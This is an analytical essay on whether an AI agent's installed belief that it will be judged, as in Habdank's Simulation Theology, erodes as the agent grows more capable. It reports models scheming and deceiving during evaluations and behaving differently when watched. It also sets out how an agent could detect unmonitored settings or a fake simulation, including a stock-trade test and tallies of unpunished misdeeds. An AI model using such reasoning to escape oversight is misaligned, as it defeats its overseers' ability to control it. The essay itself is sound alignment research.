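# Whether an AI agent's installed belief in inescapable judgment survives growing capability

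## The proposal to make an AI agent believe it will be judged

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues goals by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, and moving files or money. Developers check its safety mostly by watching it. They put it through test scenarios, read its logs and train away behavior they dislike. This works only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) reports earlier experiments in which leading models deceived and schemed during evaluations, and behaved better when they believed they were being tested. An agent like that would pass its tests and then be least reliable where it is least supervised.

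One response is to leave the supervision as it is and change what the agent believes, so that it expects a judge to see everything it does and to punish misconduct even if no human ever finds out. The main objection is that beliefs depend on evidence, so an agent that becomes better at predicting and reasoning may drop this one, and it would then stop influencing the agent's behaviour. This loss of influence is called *erosion*.

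An *installed belief* is a belief that designers deliberately put into an agent, whether or not it is true. The *judgment belief*, written J in formulas, is the installed belief that the agent's acts will meet with judgment and sanction regardless of human oversight. An agent believes a claim if it predicts and plans as though the claim were true, whether or not the agent is conscious. Its *world model* is the part that works out what is true and what will follow from its acts, and it contains J along with the agent's other beliefs, such as those about file systems. *Credence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent gives to a claim. A *terminal value* is something the agent wants for its own sake. An agent that tells the truth because it wants to be truthful acts on a terminal value, while one that does so because it expects punishment for lying acts on a belief and a wish to avoid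 the punishment.

### How strong the belief has to be

Suppose the agent is considering a forbidden act that no human will notice. The act is worth G to it. If J is true, judgment follows and costs the agent L. With credence p in J, the act has an expected value of G − pL, while leaving it alone is worth 0. An agent that maximises expected value therefore complies when

p × L > G,

and the lowest credence that still deters it, the threshold, is p* = G/L. For an act worth 10 and a judgment that costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.01. Raise the gain to 500 and it becomes 0.5.

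So the agent doesn't have to think judgment is certain, or even likely, provided the sanction is large enough. But under this rule, deterrence from any single act fails all at once. In the first example, a fall in credence from 0.9 to 0.02 doesn't change what the agent does, but a fall to 0.005 removes the deterrent. Acts offer different gains, so as the agent's credence falls, it stops being deterred from the most tempting ones first.

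Habdank uses a longer condition, pqL > G, in which q is the chance that a harmful plan triggers a sanction if the doctrine is true. The shorter rule includes q in L, which then stands for the expected loss given J. If a harmful plan triggers a sanction worth 1,000 one time in ten, the expected loss is 100, and the threshold for p for the act worth 10 rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

### Simulation Theology

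The fullest recent version of the proposal is Simulation Theology, which Habdank first posted in February 2026 and revised that October. It builds on the simulation hypothesis, the idea that someone outside our universe is running it as a computation. The rest comes from robotics, where engineers commonly train a robot's control network in a simulated world before using it in a real body. In the doctrine, an optimizer outside our universe uses it for this kind of training. The optimizer wants a network that will stay devoted to a mission in places where nobody can supervise it, and it trains that network on human lives. Only free and varied lives produce useful data. The AI exists inside the simulation and produces no such data, the optimizer has no reason to extract it, and it ends when the simulation ends.

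The doctrine gives the AI three reasons to behave well. It can share the world's purpose, which is humanity. It has a stake, because harming humanity spoils the data and makes the optimizer more likely to end the run, and the AI with it. It is also watched, because the optimizer sees the whole present state of the simulation, including covert plans. Sanctions range from nudging probabilities within physical law, through rare open breaches of that law, to ending the run. Killing or enslaving people ruins the data, but so does making their lives uniform or imposing on them the AI's own idea of a good life, however kind. Habdank has also tried to keep the doctrine from making the AI resist shutdown. Shutting down one AI does not end the run, so the threat of the run ending gives the AI no reason to resist.

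Human history contains a great deal of harm, yet the simulation is still running, so the optimizer must tolerate some harm, which is a problem for this scheme. Habdank replies that no agent inside the simulation can see where the tolerance ends, so an AI cannot treat any harm as safely below the limit. That seems hasty, because an agent that cannot observe q can still estimate it, and an expected-value reasoner will use its best estimate. Several thousand years of wars that did not end the simulation would lower that estimate, at least for harms of a familiar size. The deterrent then depends on the size of L, which includes the AI's own existence and, to the extent that the AI shares the doctrine's purpose, humanity's as well. Habdank himself names the tendency to discount small probabilities of large losses as a vulnerability.

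He would not lie to the AI. The doctrine is supposed to contradict no known fact, and its designers would present it to the AI as a constructed hypothesis, to hold with whatever credence it merits. They would publish it, and the AI would describe it truthfully to users who asked. He calls its tenets "postulates, not theorems" and says openly that he chose humanity as the purpose of the simulation because the choice serves alignment. An AI trained on these terms would start with a credence well below 1, and each of the doctrine's many separate claims lowers its prior probability. He also relies least on the observer, which he calls a "backstop", because an AI's belief in it can fail. He wants the AI to avoid harming humanity mainly because it shares the simulation's purpose, and an AI that really shares that purpose would see such harm as a loss in itself. To that extent, Simulation Theology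 is already a proposal about values as well as beliefs.

Nobody has trained the doctrine into a model, and Habdank presents every claim about its effects as a hypothesis. He outlines an experiment comparing nine versions of one model. One stays unchanged, one gets ordinary extra safety training, and one gets the full doctrine. Four others each get a single ingredient: an all-seeing observer without consequences, a threat of shutdown without the observer, a claim that the AI's survival depends on human welfare without any simulation, or a plain statement that human flourishing matters. Of the last two, one gets an equally elaborate cosmology with no bearing on conduct, and the other gets the doctrine's rules without the story behind them. Researchers would then measure deception, covert action and acceptance of shutdown in matched situations, with and without signs of observation. Habdank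 says the bare rules would be preferable if they did as well as the full doctrine.

Habdank expects the doctrine's advantage to increase with model size, and grants that the case for it weakens if the advantage shrinks. This prediction is fair and useful because the scheme is meant for systems too capable to supervise. However, his robustness test covers only pressure that brings "no new evidence", such as rhetoric, incentives to abandon the doctrine and forged messages from the optimizer. A model could pass this test and still abandon the doctrine after learning something new.

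Habdank acknowledges that if reflection or new evidence lowers the AI's credence in the doctrine, alignment that rests on it weakens too, and the AI might conclude that its designers deceived it. A superintelligent system might reject the doctrine if it judged some alternative simpler or better supported. He proposes keeping monitoring and other controls in place and using the doctrine to complement them.

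The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a precursor to the idea, *anthropic capture*, in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's entry on the term defines it as a method of control in which an advanced AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to act in ways its simulators will reward. The AI does not need to be certain, as the compliance rule would lead one to expect. But anthropic capture alone does not specify what the simulators want. An AI could suspect that it lives in a simulation without knowing whether the simulators care about human beings, about paperclips or about nothing it could affect. Most of what Simulation Theology adds is meant to specify what they want.

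### What belief in a watching god does to people

No experiment on an AI can yet show whether such a belief restrains conduct, but psychologists have looked for a similar effect in people. The best-known study, *God Is Watching You* (Shariff and Norenzayan, 2007), used the dictator game, in which one player receives money, here ten one-dollar coins, and decides alone how much to leave for an anonymous stranger. Half of the 50 participants first unscrambled sentences containing words such as "divine", "God" and "prophet". This technique, called priming, brings an idea to mind without drawing attention to it. The primed group left $4.22 on average, and the others left $1.84. In a second study of 75 adults, the averages were $4.56 after religious words, $2.56 after neutral words, and $4.44 after words such as "jury", "court" and "police".

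Even taken at face value, these results only partly support the watching-judge idea. Shariff and Norenzayan leave open whether the words aroused a sense of supernatural watchers or simply made people think of generosity. Among participants who had seen no religious words, how strongly they believed in God did not predict how much they gave. If this carries over to machines at all, a belief would have to be active at the moment of choice, not merely present in the world model. Two earlier experiments that Shariff and Norenzayan describe come closer to installing a belief. In one, three-year-olds were less inclined to open a forbidden box after an experimenter told them that an invisible "Princess Alice" was in the room. In the other, students cheated less readily on a computer test after someone mentioned a ghost in the testing room.

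The priming result has not replicated well. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists two for *God Is Watching You* and classes both as failures. Gomes and McCullough (2015), who registered their plan in advance, found no statistically significant effect of religious priming on giving. Miyatake and Higuchi (2017) also failed to replicate the result, with Japanese students.

Pooling the studies has not settled the matter. A meta-analysis by Shariff et al., covering 93 studies and 11,653 participants, found a robust effect of religious priming overall but no reliable effect on people who were not religious. Van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, then applied two corrections to the same data for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers to shelve the rest. One correction put the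 true effect at −0.002 standard deviations, effectively zero. The other gave strong evidence for an effect of around 0.3. Van Elk and colleagues also calculated that if the effect on prosocial behaviour were 0.18, the earlier meta-analysis's own corrected estimate, a study would need 766 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas the original experiments had 50 and 75.

Ruberto (2024), in *Divine Prosociality*, pooled 19 priming experiments that used the dictator game and found an effect of 0.243, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.073 to 0.412. He saw no sign of publication bias, but the results varied so much between experiments that the average may not describe any of them. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), a preregistered analysis of economic games at up to 15 field sites, found that a god's perceived concern with morality had no reliable direct effect on cooperation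 across cultures, though it cites some evidence that belief in supernatural monitoring and punishment makes people more cooperative.

Read cautiously, these experiments suggest that reminders of a watching god make believers slightly more generous, if they have any effect. Non-religious people respond weakly, which fits the compliance rule, since someone whose credence is near zero has little to fear. But almost all of these experiments remind people of a belief they already hold or lack, and the gain at stake is ten dollars. None of them shows whether better reasoners keep such a belief for more or less time than other people, so the human evidence is relevant to whether J can work but barely relevant to whether it lasts.

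### Three versions of the belief

How long J can last depends a good deal on which J the designers install.

The designers might install a false belief that the agent can test by observation. Suppose they train the agent to believe that an automatic auditor halts any agent within an hour of a violation, when no such auditor exists. This agent or others will commit violations, and no auditor will halt them. An agent that keeps track of what happens around it will then have enough evidence to discover the deception.

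They might instead choose an unfalsifiable belief, one under which every possible observation is as probable as it would be if the belief were false. An example is belief in a judge who passes sentence only after the agent's last observation. Simulation Theology is close to unfalsifiable. Its mildest interventions look like chance, termination leaves no witnesses, and Habdank does not claim that anyone has observed an intervention. But the doctrine also allows for open violations of physical law, and a judge who often thwarted harmful plans would leave a pattern that an agent could look for. More frequent sanctions raise q, and so strengthen the deterrent, but they also make the belief easier to check. An unfalsifiable belief can still be true, and Simulation Theology could be true for all anyone can show.

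The designers could instead make the belief true by building the auditor. It would log every act and impose the penalty without waiting for a person to look, and an agent with a better world model would be more certain that it exists. The designers would not have to deceive the agent, but they would have to keep the auditor working as the agent gets better at finding gaps in it. If the agent learns to evade the auditor, J stops being true, and an accurate world model will reflect this.

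## Why beliefs answer to evidence and values do not

The erosion argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The installed belief is part of the agent's world model.
2. As an agent becomes more capable, it gets better at prediction.
3. Better prediction corrects false beliefs.
4. The agent's good behaviour depends on the installed belief.
5. Therefore the good behaviour fails as the agent becomes more capable.

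Which premise a designer can deny depends on the version of the belief. A designer who installs a belief in an imaginary auditor has to accept premise 3, because that belief is false and testable, but can deny premise 4 by giving the agent other reasons to behave well. A designer who chooses an unfalsifiable belief can deny premise 3 instead. An agent corrects a belief when something the belief led it to expect fails to happen, and a judge who passes sentence after the agent's last observation gives it nothing to expect before then. A designer who builds a real auditor can accept premise 3, because it concerns only false beliefs and this belief is true. The argument therefore also needs the premise that J is false, which the list leaves out.

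Premise 2 has exceptions, because an agent could get much better at designing proteins without learning anything about auditors. But designers want J for agents that act widely with little supervision, and those agents need a good model of who is watching and what happens afterwards. Premise 4 is a matter of degree, since the observer in Habdank's scheme is only a backstop. The conclusion also leaves open when the agent's conduct would change, because with a low threshold its credence can fall a long way first.

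People who conclude that designers should install values instead must also claim that better prediction does not correct values the way it corrects beliefs. This claim has a long history in philosophy.

### Direction of fit

David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the view now called Humean as a strict divide between belief and desire, in which a person will act only if a separate desire contributes, whatever they believe.

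The judgment belief J restrains an agent only if the agent also wants to avoid the sanction. If an agent were certain of judgment but did not care what the judge did to it, the loss L in the compliance rule would be zero, and J would not restrain it. The erosion argument is about the belief rather than the desire.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) supplied the usual illustration of how beliefs and desires differ. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If both lists say "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket and the detective should change his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*). A belief is like the detective's list, which has to match the world, and a desire is like the shopper's, which the world has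 to match. Anscombe herself was drawing a narrower distinction, between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance, which later readers recast as one about direction of fit (Frost 2012).

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, turned the metaphor into a test. A belief that X tends to disappear when the person perceives that X is false, whereas a desire that X tends to persist and disposes the person to make X true. Someone who believes a door is shut stops believing it when they see the door open, but someone who wants the door shut still wants that and gets up to close it. Smith used this distinction to defend Hume's view that every motivating reason includes a desire. He argued that having a motivating reason means having a goal, that a goal is a state the world must fit, and that only desires are states of that kind.

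Smith's test provides most of the support required for the erosion argument. An agent that believes in an automatic auditor gets evidence against that belief when it sees a violation go unpunished. But an agent that wants to be truthful still wants this after noticing that it has just misled someone, and so has a reason to correct the error.

Smith's test describes only a tendency, though. People sometimes keep beliefs despite what they see, and they sometimes lose desires because of what they see, as when a football supporter stops caring about a match once the team is four goals down. These exceptions weaken the erosion argument only a little, because it concerns agents that are getting better at correcting their beliefs. Unfalsifiable beliefs are a bigger problem for it. Smith's test covers what happens when someone perceives that X is false, and nobody can perceive that no judge is waiting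 after the last observation. The belief in such a judge is still part of the world model, but the test gives no reason to expect it to disappear.

### What prediction error can correct

In machine learning, the asymmetry comes from how models are trained. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, in the direction that would have reduced the error. If a false belief leads to bad predictions, it adds to the error, so further training on accurate text tends to remove it. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, but it can still correct a false belief by reasoning about what it reads in logs, files and search results.

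A terminal value is not a prediction. Suppose an agent wants people to have accurate information, then learns that most people are misinformed, that lying benefits the liar, and that its designers trained this desire into it. These facts could change its plans, but none of them conflicts with the desire, because the desire is not an estimate of how well informed people are.

An observation can still leave a value with nothing to apply to. In a discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology*, a post about what happens to values when someone's picture of the world changes, one contributor imagines a child who looks forward all day to a cake his mother promised to bake, then comes home to find that she was too busy. He no longer believes there will be cake, but he still likes it. The contributor thinks religious people who found out that God does not exist would likewise still be the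 kind of people who would value God if there were one.

*Being wrong in ethics* divides such a value into parts. Someone who values praising a god that does not exist may be drawn to humility, holiness, the ecstatic feeling of worship and the expression of gratitude. Some of these wants could remain after the person stops believing in the god. This matters if J's content is written as a value, because an agent that wants to please its judge loses the object of that want when it stops believing in the judge. An agent that wants people to come to no harm does not have this problem, because the people exist.

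Experience also seems to change people's deepest aims. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* discusses a person who as a teenager thought some goal Z was the highest objective of human existence and later found this embarrassing. Perhaps the person's real values stayed the same and they came to know them better. A commenter disagrees, and thinks the values simply changed and there was no deeper, unobserved value underneath. On the first description, observations can correct people's beliefs about their own values. On the second, the value changed, but nothing showed it to be false. Neither description has an observation refuting a terminal value.

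### "Reality hits back"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this asymmetry central to his case that aligning advanced AI is very hard. Point 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, starts from the claim that questions such as "What's the environment really like?" have something close to a single answer. When a system has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions." If the part of the system that updates beliefs is broken, its predictions suffer too, and gradient descent repairs it in a way that fits with the rest of the predictive machinery.

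Yudkowsky thinks goals are different from beliefs. There are endlessly many possible utility functions, which rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and an agent could reflect on many of them and still endorse them. A goal that produces good behaviour in every training case may produce terrible behaviour elsewhere, and the training cases will not reveal this. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes. Human reasoning turned out to work even in places as unfamiliar as the Moon, but humans did not adopt passing on their genes as a goal, and they invented contraception.

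Yudkowsky presents this as a problem for values, since no pressure pushes an AI towards the right ones. It also matters for the choice between installing a belief and installing a value. Better prediction would neither remove a good value that designers had managed to install nor repair a slightly wrong one. But it would work against a false belief, even if the designers had installed exactly the belief they meant to.

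The following year, a commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, made a similar argument under Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on whether language models had made alignment look easier. The commenter argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that makes an AI worse at astrophysics will probably make it worse at economics too, so training on either subject tends to expose the flaw. But caring less about human welfare need not make the AI worse at either subject.

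A critic in the same discussion answered that this is true only if developers allow it. A network learns by gradient descent, which reduces a measure of error called the loss function, and developers decide what that function includes. If half the training examples reward good conduct, wrong preferences raise the loss as much as wrong facts do. The feedback can also become more detailed. A model that has learned never to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will be penalized for missing the exception. Barnett added some support a year later, when he observed that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

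The critic is right about training, and the point applies to beliefs as well. If developers reward a model for talking and acting as if J were true, their loss function penalises the accurate belief. Premise 3 therefore doesn't hold for every kind of training. It becomes more plausible once the agent is at work, drawing conclusions from observations that no developer has graded. An agent useful enough to work unsupervised will draw many such conclusions.

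The reply to the critic included an example that fits J closely. Developers want an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with diamond, but they get one that wants to compute digits of pi and believes that making diamond is the best way to do so, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. In training it behaves exactly like the AI they intended, so no loss function based on behaviour can distinguish the two. Similarly, an agent that expects judgment behaves well because it believes that doing so serves something else it cares about. In both cases, the difference shows only when the belief changes. Developers could therefore come to rely on a belief like J without having chosen to install one.

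### The flat-earth argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest argument for premise 3 in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They ask how one would make an AI believe that the Earth is flat. It might be easy with an immature system. Developers could collect a dataset in which only flat-earthers discuss the planet's shape, and they might get a chatbot that sincerely held the belief.

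Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a belief that the Earth is flat to last as the system gets better at thinking, because many other facts depend on the Earth's shape. Ships sink below the horizon as they sail away, and the motions of the other planets are also evidence that the Earth is round. Eratosthenes calculated the Earth's circumference in antiquity from shadows and trigonometry. Developers could keep the AI from seeing rocket photographs, but to protect the belief fully they would also have to keep it from learning about shadows, tides and trigonometry, which would make it useless for most purposes.

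The argument is that a mind good at prediction can't work from a table of separate facts, because the world is too large for one. It needs general habits, such as noticing anomalies, forming hypotheses and looking for ways to test them. The same habits apply to every subject, so designers can't switch them off for one belief without weakening them elsewhere. A scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would work it out again. Even if a surgeon could block that conclusion in the scientist's brain, the scientist might notice the anomalies, and then notice that something was preventing the obvious explanation. An AI in that position might be able to build another AI without the block.

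A small anomaly can be enough to show that a belief is false. Newton's physics worked almost everywhere, but Mercury's orbit departed from it very slightly, and this helped Einstein see that the theory was wrong. There is far more evidence against a flat Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build one that makes excellent predictions while keeping one lasting false belief. But they think nobody is likely to manage this in a superintelligence with anything like today's tools. On their account, the erosion argument therefore depends on the limits of current engineering, and better control over what happens inside a network would weaken it. They also think that trained restraints on an AI's goals would give way for similar reasons, which would remove part of the advantage of installing values.

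The flat Earth is a favourable example for the argument because few falsehoods conflict with so many observable facts. The imaginary auditor can be checked against fewer facts, but still enough, since a real one should leave records, use computing power and stop agents that misbehave. A judge who acts only after the last observation would leave no evidence to check. General habits of checking will find an error only if it has observable consequences, so the argument is strong against testable versions of J and much weaker against unfalsifiable ones.

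### Making an AI think it is in a simulation

The supplement also has a page on a proposal close to J, *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* Yudkowsky and Soares report hearing the proposal from senior people at AI companies. Developers would train an AI in a small simulated world, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When the AI reached the real world, it might suspect that this was also a simulation and hold back from seizing power in case its true creators were still watching.

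Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would see through this. They note that models can already often tell that they are being tested, and cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. They add that the real world differs from any simulation developers could build. It contains a believable account of how the AI came to exist, including the people who made it and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its physical laws are simple and don't look like a video game with an AI added on. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a superintelligent AI could test whether its world is real by making a clever trade on the stock market and watching the billion or so human trades that follow over the next day. Developers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but they would find it very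 hard to fake how a world of human-level traders responds to a superhuman one.

These arguments apply to simulations run by the AI's developers. Simulation Theology puts its optimizer outside the whole universe, where a rich history and simple physics are no evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares address that possibility in a footnote, with a different argument. They allow that a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators beyond physics, but see no reason for it to think that such simulators care how it treats people. It might as well worry about an alien who would be upset if it did not kill people. They weigh these remote possibilities against the resources that humans control, which would almost certainly be useful to the AI.

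Here the AI has compared the judge with other things that might equally be true and given each a low probability, without observing anything that refutes the judge. Habdank's doctrine specifies what the optimizer wants, but a purpose chosen to serve alignment gives the AI no evidence about actual simulators. If the footnote is right, an unfalsifiable J can lose its influence on behaviour without any failed prediction, and Premise 3 would be too narrow an account of how erosion happens.

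### If desires follow beliefs

The asymmetry also depends on beliefs and values being separate in the way Hume thought, and many philosophers deny that they are. In *Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, Pettit (1987) replied that Smith had neither identified the central issue between Humeans and anti-Humeans nor settled it in Hume's favour. Some anti-Humeans think there are states with features of both belief and desire, which *Towards a Procedural Deontology* calls "besires". The conviction that cruelty is wrong might be one, if holding it means being moved to act against cruelty.

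Smith argued that besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires, are incoherent because no state can have both directions of fit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reply that there is no contradiction if the two directions apply to different claims. Someone who believes that racism is wrong, and is moved by that belief, wants there to be less racism. They do not want to make it false that racism is wrong. Their state has to match the world on whether racism is wrong, while the world has to match their state on how much racism there is. The notes conclude that Smith's only remaining argument is that besires are an unnecessary addition, since they explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires cannot.

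David Lewis tried to refute one form of anti-Humeanism with mathematics. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a sequel in 1996, he considered the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Write C for credence, V(A) for how strongly the agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and A° for the claim that A is good. The thesis is then

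V(A) = C(A°).

Lewis's argument also assumes what philosophers call Invariance, that how desirable A is does not depend on whether A is true. If so, learning that A is true should leave V(A) where it was. By the thesis it should then leave the credence in A° where it was too, which means that A and A° must be statistically independent:

C(A° given A) = C(A°).

A rational agent cannot keep its credence in A° equal to its credence in A° given A as evidence comes in. Suppose it gives A a credence of 0.5 and A° a credence of 0.4, and treats them as independent, so that its credence in both is 0.2 and its credence in at least one is 0.7. It now learns that at least one of them is true. Its credence in A° rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, but its credence in A° given A is still 0.4, because A already entails that at least one is true. The two credences now differ, so an agent that updates in this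 ordinary way must violate either the thesis or Invariance.

*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) proves a stronger version of the result and then suggests ways around it. An anti-Humean could adopt a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, or could say that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express the anti-Humean view at all. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) identifies an "indexicality loophole". If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, the meaning of A° can change as the agent learns, and the proof fails.

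Others questioned Lewis's assumptions. Stefánsson argues in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Invariance conflicts with certain assumptions of decision theory. Campbell goes further in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, arguing that the proof relies on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed replacing the thesis with the claim that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is an average over how good they might be. He argued that this claim is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. In *Desire Expectation Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson refute every version of Lewis's thesis that allows only two levels of goodness, but find that versions with many levels are consistent if the content of claims about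 value can vary. Lewis's proof therefore rules out a simple formula but leaves open the wider idea that desires follow beliefs about what is good.

If that idea is right, an agent's values could change when its beliefs about goodness do, and calling something a value would not by itself protect it from reasoning. Ordinary prediction error would still give the agent little reason to revise those beliefs, because an agent that thinks cruelty is bad and one that thinks it is harmless can agree on every measurement. In this respect a belief about goodness is more like an unfalsifiable J than like a belief in an auditor. The asymmetry that premise 3 needs is therefore between states that yield testable predictions and states that don't, which only roughly matches the distinction between beliefs and values.

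### Networks without separate parts

Premise 1 puts the installed belief in a world model, which assumes that an agent has separate components for facts and wants. Engineers could build an agent that way, but training does not guarantee it. The alignment researcher David Lorell says that in the usual picture, the part of an agent that chooses actions takes two inputs, a world model and something like a value function. He doubts that this picture is general enough, and says that until we know what values are, it is unclear whether an agent could pursue any given set of values regardless of what its world looks like.

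Shard theory, an account of how rewards shape values in brains and trained networks, offers an alternative. When a baby turns around and drinks some juice, the reward strengthens both its sense that the juice is behind it and its habit of turning to grab it. After many repetitions, the baby's habits and its picture of the world have grown together. If a language model learned J in a similar way, "a judge sees this" and "don't do this" might be a single learned response, with no step in which the model multiplies its credence in judgment by a loss.

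The erosion argument would then be harder to apply, but that would not make J safe. The response might keep working after the model learned that no judge exists, much as people who have stopped believing in hell may still flinch at blasphemy. Premise 4 would then be false, because the good behaviour would no longer depend on the belief. But this knowledge might instead weaken the response, since the two share so much of the same network. The amount of overlap isn't enough to predict which would happen.

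Developers can test for the difference without finding a separate belief inside the network. They could give a model strong evidence that nobody will judge its acts and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the behaviour depends on something that works as a belief, however the network stores it. Habdank's proposed comparison between the full doctrine and its bare rules would help, because a model trained only on the rules isn't taught about a judge, so the evidence would have no such belief to undermine.

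Capability may also make the parts easier to tell apart. A model that has only learned responses to familiar situations can manage with facts and habits mixed together. An agent that must plan for new goals in unfamiliar places needs knowledge it can use for any goal, which is the kind of general predictive machinery that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If they are right about how such agents must work, premise 1 could be a poor description of today's models but a better one of more capable agents, which are the agents for which designers would most want J.

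## How evidence wears down a false belief

Probability theory gives the rate at which an agent should lose a false belief, as long as the belief has consequences the agent can observe. The rate depends on how many relevant observations the agent makes and how strongly each one counts against the belief. A more capable agent tends to make more of these observations and get stronger evidence from each.

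### Updating in odds form

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the agent's odds on a claim before it observes something, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is half as probable if J is true as if it is false halves the odds on J. An observation that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Yudkowsky's example in *What is Evidence?* is a machine that beeps when someone enters the winning lottery numbers. If it also beeps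 for all losing numbers, the beep doesn't help identify the winning ones.

A likelihood ratio always compares J with an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competitor is the claim that only the people who oversee the agent judge its acts.

### A worked example

Suppose designers train an agent to believe J with 99% credence. In this version of J, each misdeed the agent knows about has a 5% chance of bringing a visible sanction that no human imposed. No judge exists, so no such sanction comes. The probability that a misdeed brings no such sanction is 0.95 if J is true and 1 if it is false, so each unsanctioned misdeed multiplies the odds of J by 0.95. After n such misdeeds, the odds are 99 × 0.95ⁿ to 1.

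| Unpunished misdeeds | Odds on J | Credence in J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 90 | about even | 49% |
| 135 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 180 | 1 to 103 | 1% |
| 225 | 1 to 1,039 | 0.1% |

The credence falls slowly at first. After 50 cases the agent is still 88% sure of J, and a test at that point would suggest that the training had worked. But the odds shrink by the same proportion with each case, and after about 180 cases the credence is down to 1%. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the agent accepts 99% as its starting credence, which it might stop doing if it learned that its designers had put the belief there.

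With the earlier figures, an act worth 10 and an expected loss of 1,000, the threshold p* = G/L is 0.01, so deterrence lasts until about the 180th case. If the loss were 20, deterrence would fail after 90 cases. It would last until case 225 with a loss of 10,000, and until case 270 with a loss of 100,000. Every tenfold increase in L delays failure by about 45 cases, because 0.95⁴⁵ is roughly one tenth. Making the judgment a million times worse would therefore delay failure by about 270 cases. The credence falls just as fast whatever the size of L, so any finite sanction eventually stops working.

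An agent that J deters commits few misdeeds, so it produces little of this evidence itself. It has to learn from other agents' misdeeds, from records, or from its own mistakes. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents that repeatedly act, observe a consequence and update their beliefs. What such an agent learns can depend on what it does. Once the deterred agent's credence in J falls below the threshold for the most tempting acts, it may start to commit them, and each one that goes unpunished adds to the evidence. Its credence could therefore fall faster after the first lapse.

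Designers could slow the fall in credence by leaving the rate of punishment vague. Suppose the agent thinks that, if there is a judge, every rate of visible sanction from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A run of n unpunished misdeeds then has a probability of 1/(n + 1) under J, and it takes 9,800 cases to bring the credence from 99% to 1%. But the agent also learns to expect few sanctions from any judge that exists. After n unpunished misdeeds, it thinks such a judge would visibly punish the next one with a probability of 1/(n + 2). By Habdank's longer condition, pqL > G, a sanction of 1,000 would stop deterring an act worth 10 after 60 cases, when the agent's credence in the judge was still 62%. This assumes that the agent fears only visible sanctions, and the prospect of later punishment could still deter it.

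### How capability speeds up the decline

A more capable agent can find more cases of unpunished misdeeds. A person might take years to hear of 180, but an agent that reads the logs of thousands of other agents could find that many during one task. These would have to be separate incidents, since ten reports of the same misdeed count as one case.

A capable agent can also learn more from each case, because it is better at telling a sanction from an accident. Suppose a fifth of all jobs run into trouble for ordinary reasons, such as a crashed server, and the agent can't distinguish this from punishment. If J is true, 24% of misdeeds lead to trouble, because the chance of escaping both accident and sanction is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A misdeed without trouble still multiplies the odds on J by 0.95, but one followed by trouble multiplies them by 1.2. These changes nearly cancel out, so the agent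 needs about 2,000 cases on average to go from 99% to 1% confidence in J. An agent that can trace all trouble to its cause still needs only 180.

It can also work out what else would have to be true if J were true, and then check. Yudkowsky argues in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that facts are connected in so many ways that liars often fail to imagine all the other facts they would need to distort. Someone who shows a geologist a pebble and claims it came from a certain beach may not know that it is the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough. In another example, a man falsely claims to have been on a business trip and, when asked about it, invents secret negotiations with a client. When his listener offers to ring his boss to thank him, the man has to say that the boss is out.

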